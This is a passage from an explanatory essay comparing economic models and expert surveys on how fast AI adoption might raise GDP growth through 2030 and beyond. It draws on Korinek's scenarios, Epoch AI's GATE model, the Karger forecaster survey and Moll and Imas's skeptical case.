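| m · d · a | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

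In the extreme scenario, AI makes the work it affects 2.2 times as productive. The product of the three numbers is 20 times as large as in the modest scenario. Faster diffusion accounts for a factor of three, and better AI for a factor of almost seven.

The scenarios change every assumption at once, so they don't show how slow adoption would affect growth from very capable AI. The next table combines the AI of one scenario with the diffusion of another. Its figures are new calculations that use the model's equations but leave out unemployment. The published figures for the extreme scenario are lower than those in the last row because displaced workers in the full model take time to find new jobs.

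| AI | Diffusion in 2030 | m · d · a | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.012 | +1.6% | 2% |
| Modest | 0.6 | 0.036 | +5% | 4% |
| Extreme | 0.2 | 0.08 | +12% | 6% |
| Extreme | 0.6 | 0.24 | +43% | 19% |

Cutting diffusion from 0.6 to 0.2 removes almost three-quarters of the gain from the most capable AI and lowers growth from 19% to 6%. The economy would then look much like the substantial scenario, in which AI is weaker but firms use it twice as often, and we could not tell the two apart from GDP figures alone.

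The GDP gain also depends on how much investment rises when capital earns more. In the main version of the model, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns, and GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI. If the capital stock grows by only 1%, GDP is 21% higher. If it can grow without limit at the usual return, GDP is 43% higher.

Americans seem to expect a large gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6%, close to the gain in the substantial scenario.

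Economists who read a draft disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI will speed up technological progress. Anthropic's own institute published the paper, and the company has a stake in the subject.

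### Why 2030 is too early to tell

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, which is too early to tell a delay from a cap, largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. All three scenarios assume that diffusion follows an S-curve that eventually reaches 100%, so slow adoption can only delay growth in this model. If we extend the curves, AI reaches 90% diffusion in about 2032 in the extreme scenario and about 2045 in the modest one.

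As with the two adoption curves compared earlier, a version of the modest scenario that levelled off at 25% diffusion could stay within just over one percentage point of the original from mid-2026 to 2030. By 2040, diffusion would be 25% in that version and 72% in the original.

Running the model for longer would also introduce a cap unrelated to adoption, because AI in the model can affect only cognitive work, which makes up 62% of all work. Even if AI did all of that work at almost no cost, and capital were plentiful, output would level off at about seven times what it would have been without AI. Growth of 30% a year would reach that cap in a little over seven years. Robots that could do the remaining work would remove the cap.

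### Models without an adoption step

The Epoch AI simulation mentioned earlier comes from a larger model, which the group describes in *GATE* (2025). In each period, the world invests part of its output in chips and AI research. The resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. This raises output, some of which pays for more chips.

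The model includes friction in investment, because adding chips or other capital quickly costs extra. But it has no separate stage in which firms learn to use AI. Epoch AI defines full automation as the point when AI can do every task, whether or not it does them all.

With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. To see what might tame the model, it added three obstacles:

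- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest too little in it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. In the default version, growth could reach 20% or more when AI had automated only 30%. But even with all three, growth still became explosive at around full automation.

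These obstacles mostly fade as automation advances. Investors stop worrying about a limit of 30% once AI has passed it, and workers' failure to move stops mattering when there are no human tasks left to move to. We can therefore learn little from Epoch AI's experiment about obstacles that prevent full automation, such as a law that reserves some work for people. In the earlier S-curve calculations, stopping the rollout at 90% of tasks kept growth below 30%.

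The model's investment figures are another reason for caution. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Adding the first two obstacles lowered that share to about 15%, still far more than the world spent. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference, including fear of future regulation and doubt about the cost of automating physical work, but says it can't identify the main one.

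Slow adoption could be part of the explanation. *GATE* finds the best path for a planner who controls all investment and wants to maximise people's consumption over time. A real investor has to find customers, and may hold back if those customers will take ten years to reorganise.

Epoch AI acknowledges opposing criticisms of the model. Sceptics point out that it omits diffusion, the robots needed for manual work, and market power. Some AI researchers think it is too conservative because it omits general productivity growth outside AI and AI that rapidly improves its own software.

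Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, addresses the narrower question of how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100%. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts the chance that this transition takes less than a year at about 40%, less than three years at 70% and less than ten years at 90%, if training the fully capable AI takes about 10³¹ calculations using 2020's methods.

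Those odds are about what AI could do. Davidson calls this "capabilities takeoff" and distinguishes it from "impact takeoff", which depends much more on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. AI could go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in a year while the economy took decades to change, if the barriers to using it fell one at a time. The economy could also change faster than AI did if a ten-year legal ban ended and firms could start using ten years of progress at once.

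However, a model without adoption problems doesn't always produce explosive growth. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 in two kinds of economy. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, AI agents can replace them, and deployment succeeds without major transition costs or policy limits. Agents added a mean of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth (median 2.6), and the economies that used them grew by 4–6% a year on average.

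In Sytsma's simulations where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, they added 25 percentage points or more to growth by 2045. The most important factors were how much computing power it took to run an agent and how much the economy invested in computing. So someone who forecasts 5% growth may expect AI workers to be expensive rather than adoption to be slow.

### What forecasters expect

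Forecasters can allow for adoption without putting it into an equation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

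Respondents forecast US growth first without assuming any scenario, then under each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and works as cheaply and reliably as they do. The researchers reminded respondents that this scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration difficulties might delay AI's use.

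The table gives the median forecasts of average yearly GDP growth.

| | 2025–29, expected | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, expected | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median growth forecast was close to 30%, even for the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2045–49 would exceed 7%, and the typical AI expert saw the same chance that it would exceed 9.3%.

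Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, and they often cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In *On not feeling the AGI*, a blogger questions such comparisons, asking why AI with human-level abilities should spread into everything, as transistors did, and otherwise leave the world looking much the same.

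A simple delay does not easily explain the forecasts for the late 2040s. By then, AI in the rapid scenario would have been better than people at most tasks for at least 15 years. If slow adoption had held growth back for a decade or two, growth should be rising quickly by then, but economists expected it to rise only from 3.3% to 3.5%.

The economists' figures imply that rapid AI progress would leave the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they expect it to be. If AI eventually made output ten times as large, one extra percentage point of growth a year would take more than two centuries to produce that gain. So they must expect a delay of more than 20 years, a total gain far below tenfold, or a lasting limit on growth, but the survey had no question about which.

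The economists also expected firms to use AI. In the rapid scenario, the median economist thought generative AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks in 2030, and growth from 2024 to 2030 averages about 7% a year. That growth rate is more than twice the economists' forecast, although the amount of AI use is roughly similar. Some of the difference arises because AI that assists a worker does less than AI that replaces one. But the comparison suggests that slow adoption is only part of the reason the economists expected so little growth.

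Karger and colleagues suggest another possible reason. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently next to each question, and respondents may have stayed too close to them. The sample is also small, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. Weighting the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited made little difference to the main results.

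### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham collected forecasts of AI-driven growth for 2025–2035 and concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people who expect explosive growth and people who don't would mostly agree about adoption if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

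| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement among forecasters. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy.

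This result depends partly on how little growth the respondents expected. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. If it adds 28 points, taking growth from 2% to 30%, the same move raises expected growth by about 3.6 points. Among people who expected an effect that large, disagreement about AI's abilities could easily account for most of the disagreement about growth.

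The scenarios are also broad, so two people could both choose "rapid" while one imagined AI slightly better than a human worker and the other imagined far more capable AI. Karger and colleagues count any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. They think this effect is small because respondents' written explanations described similar kinds of AI. But they accept that their sample may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.

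A separate panel offers some support for their conclusion. In February 2026, its members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than respondents to the main survey had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. If views about AI were driving those forecasts, we would expect them to differ more.

Both conclusions could be right about different people. Cunningham's collection includes AI insiders, many of whom predict double-digit growth. A typical economist may expect AI to be less capable than they do, and may also expect less growth from any given level of capability. Economists seem to disagree with each other mainly about how much growth a given level of capability would produce.

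### The case against double-digit growth by 2040

Moll and Imas are a clear exception to Cunningham's rule. They share the insiders' view of AI, describing themselves as "extremely bullish on AI", but not the insiders' growth forecasts. They were replying to predictions such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade, and to advice from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to expect the economy to start doubling yearly in the 2030s.

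They recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time would feel like an enormous change, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. At 30% a year, output would be about 51 times as large after 15 years.

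An economy that grew by only 3% a year for the first five years would have to grow by 24% a year for the next ten to become ten times as rich within 15 years of the start. Anyone who predicts a huge gain by a fixed date but accepts that adoption will begin slowly therefore has to predict even faster growth later, or choose a later date.

Thinking in levels is a useful check because it makes people notice how large the claim of explosive growth is, but it isn't an argument against the claim. Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and they show that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce it if AI lets capital replace labour.

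They argue that such an explosion in practice requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

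If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 17%. They probably aren't independent, though. For example, fast automation would make heavy investment more likely.

Growth also probably doesn't need all five assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000-per-worker example involves no technical progress, so the fifth assumption is unnecessary if AI workers are cheap enough. Explosive research could help if they start out expensive.

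The assumptions also differ in what happens if they fail. If automation is merely slow, growth arrives later or less sharply. A shortage of buyers might last only until incomes and investment adjust. A failure of the second assumption could last longest. The weak-link argument applies here too, and Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services that people value for the human relationship, and scarce physical inputs as examples.

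Their conclusion that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely covers only the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for that period, but stress that this isn't a forecast. Their claims about the 2030s are compatible with expecting 30% growth in the 2050s.

They have also bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would lose under Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which growth per person just passes 15% in 2029. But they could win the bet even if their main argument is wrong. They would still win if growth reached 12% in 2032, which would contradict what they expect, or if it jumped to 30% in 2034, after the bet ends.
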